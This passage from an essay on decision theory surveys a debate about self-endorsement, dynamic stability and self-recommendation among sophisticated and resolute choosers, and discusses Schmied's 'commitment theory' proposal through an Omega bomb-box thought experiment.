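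Dai found the idea of wanting to commit unclear too. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, a sophisticated chooser arguably wants to commit herself to paying, but arguably she doesn't, because she knows the commitment would be futile. Dai suggested asking instead whether an agent who could modify itself to use any decision theory would keep its current one. He called this property "self-endorsement", for want of an established term. Sophisticated choice seems to lack it, because before learning how the coin landed, a sophisticated chooser would turn herself into an agent who pays.

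Sylvester Kollin replied that this sounded like self-recommendation, which Skyrms, Meacham and Pettigrew discuss. He had been considering how to extend Pettigrew's work to sophisticated and resolute choice, and thought that sophisticated choice might undermine itself, though this could depend on how one interprets the two approaches. The two ideas are similar, but Dai was asking about self-modification, which can have effects beyond changing the agent's choices. Pettigrew's test also sets aside cases like counterfactual mugging, where Omega pays people according to what they would do.

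Soto then explained that by "dynamic stability" he meant not needing commitments. He offered what he took to be an equivalent definition, that a theory is dynamically stable if it and its resolute version always act in the same way. In the terms used here, the sophisticated chooser compares as follows before the coin toss, on the assumption that she could bind or rewrite herself effectively:

| Term in the discussion | What it requires | Does she have it? |
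|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency (Dai's reading) | carrying out the plans she adopts | yes |
| Dynamic stability (Soto) | not needing commitments | no |
| Self-endorsement (Dai) | keeping her theory if free to change it | no |
| Self-recommendation (Kollin) | a theory that permits its own adoption | no |

Kollin said that Soto's definition sounded "a bit question-begging" and asked whether Soto thought dynamic instability was a normative problem. The definition is harmless as a label. But a resolute chooser automatically counts as stable under it, because she is her own resolute version, and anyone else counts as stable only by acting as a resolute chooser would. Calling instability in this sense a defect therefore assumes that resolute choice is right, which defenders of sophisticated choice deny.

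Soto's two definitions are not equivalent either. In McClennen's game, Column and her resolute version both grab if Row cannot see their intentions, but Column would still pay for a device that visibly committed her to share. Kollin added that resoluteness can mean the ability to make internal commitments, or it can mean sensitivity to the choices and events that led to the present choice, as when Machina's agent takes past risks into account.

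### Decision theory or commitment theory?

To end some of these disputes, Schmied suggests that when writers on LessWrong defend updateless choices, they should say they are doing "commitment theory" rather than decision theory. Decision theory would be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory about how people should force their future selves to be irrational. The central idea of commitment theory is a "great commitment", made as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to.

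Schmied tests the idea on a case adapted from Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover her home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is transparent and contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Omega, now long dead, put the bomb there only if it predicted that she would take the right-hand box if she saw a bomb in the left. Omega's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

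Suppose she loses 1 unit of utility from the cleaning and D units from burning to death. If she plans to take the left-hand box even when she sees a bomb, her expected loss is D divided by 10²⁴. If she plans to take the right-hand box, it is almost exactly 1. The first plan is better unless death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. But once she sees the bomb, she loses D if she takes the left-hand box and 1 if she takes the right-hand box. FDT still recommends the left-hand box. Schmied reports that Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, called this kind of recommendation "insane".

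Under Schmied's proposal, she takes the bomb out of loyalty to her past self, as someone might get up early because she told herself to the night before. She need not believe that burning to death is rational. Schmied thinks people can make such commitments, but considers it an empirical question whether anyone could keep one with her life at stake.

His proposal, like Parfit's, separates the value of a commitment from the rationality of the act it leads to. It is less successful in calling the great commitment "tautologically" good, because a commitment that would have been good to make earlier may be bad to make now. If a predictor scanned a causal decision theorist yesterday, committing herself today to take one box costs her $1,000 by her own reckoning. In reply to a similar worry, Schmied says that nobody has predicted humans accurately enough, before they made the commitment, for this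 to matter. If so, a causal decision theorist may have good reason to make the commitment, but that reason depends on a fact about the world and does not follow from the content of the commitment.

A commenter who is almost certainly Wei Dai (Schmied addresses him as "Wei") objected that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too soon. He did not want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational without first ruling out a more elegant account, on which people should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that he does not hold the commitment view and offers it mainly to start conversations with smaller claims. He also suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. The commenter replied that the compromise could win more support in the short run but, unless it were easy to undo later, cause more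 confusion about the concept of rationality in the long run.

Dai's objection identifies a goal for a theory of rationality but does not show that any theory can reach it. If rationality always means doing what one would have committed to, it is rational to take the bomb. If it means doing what is best by one's present credences and values, it can be rational to arrange to act irrationally. Schmied's proposal makes the second position easier to accept, but someone who thinks taking the bomb is rational will say that the proposal leaves out the main point.
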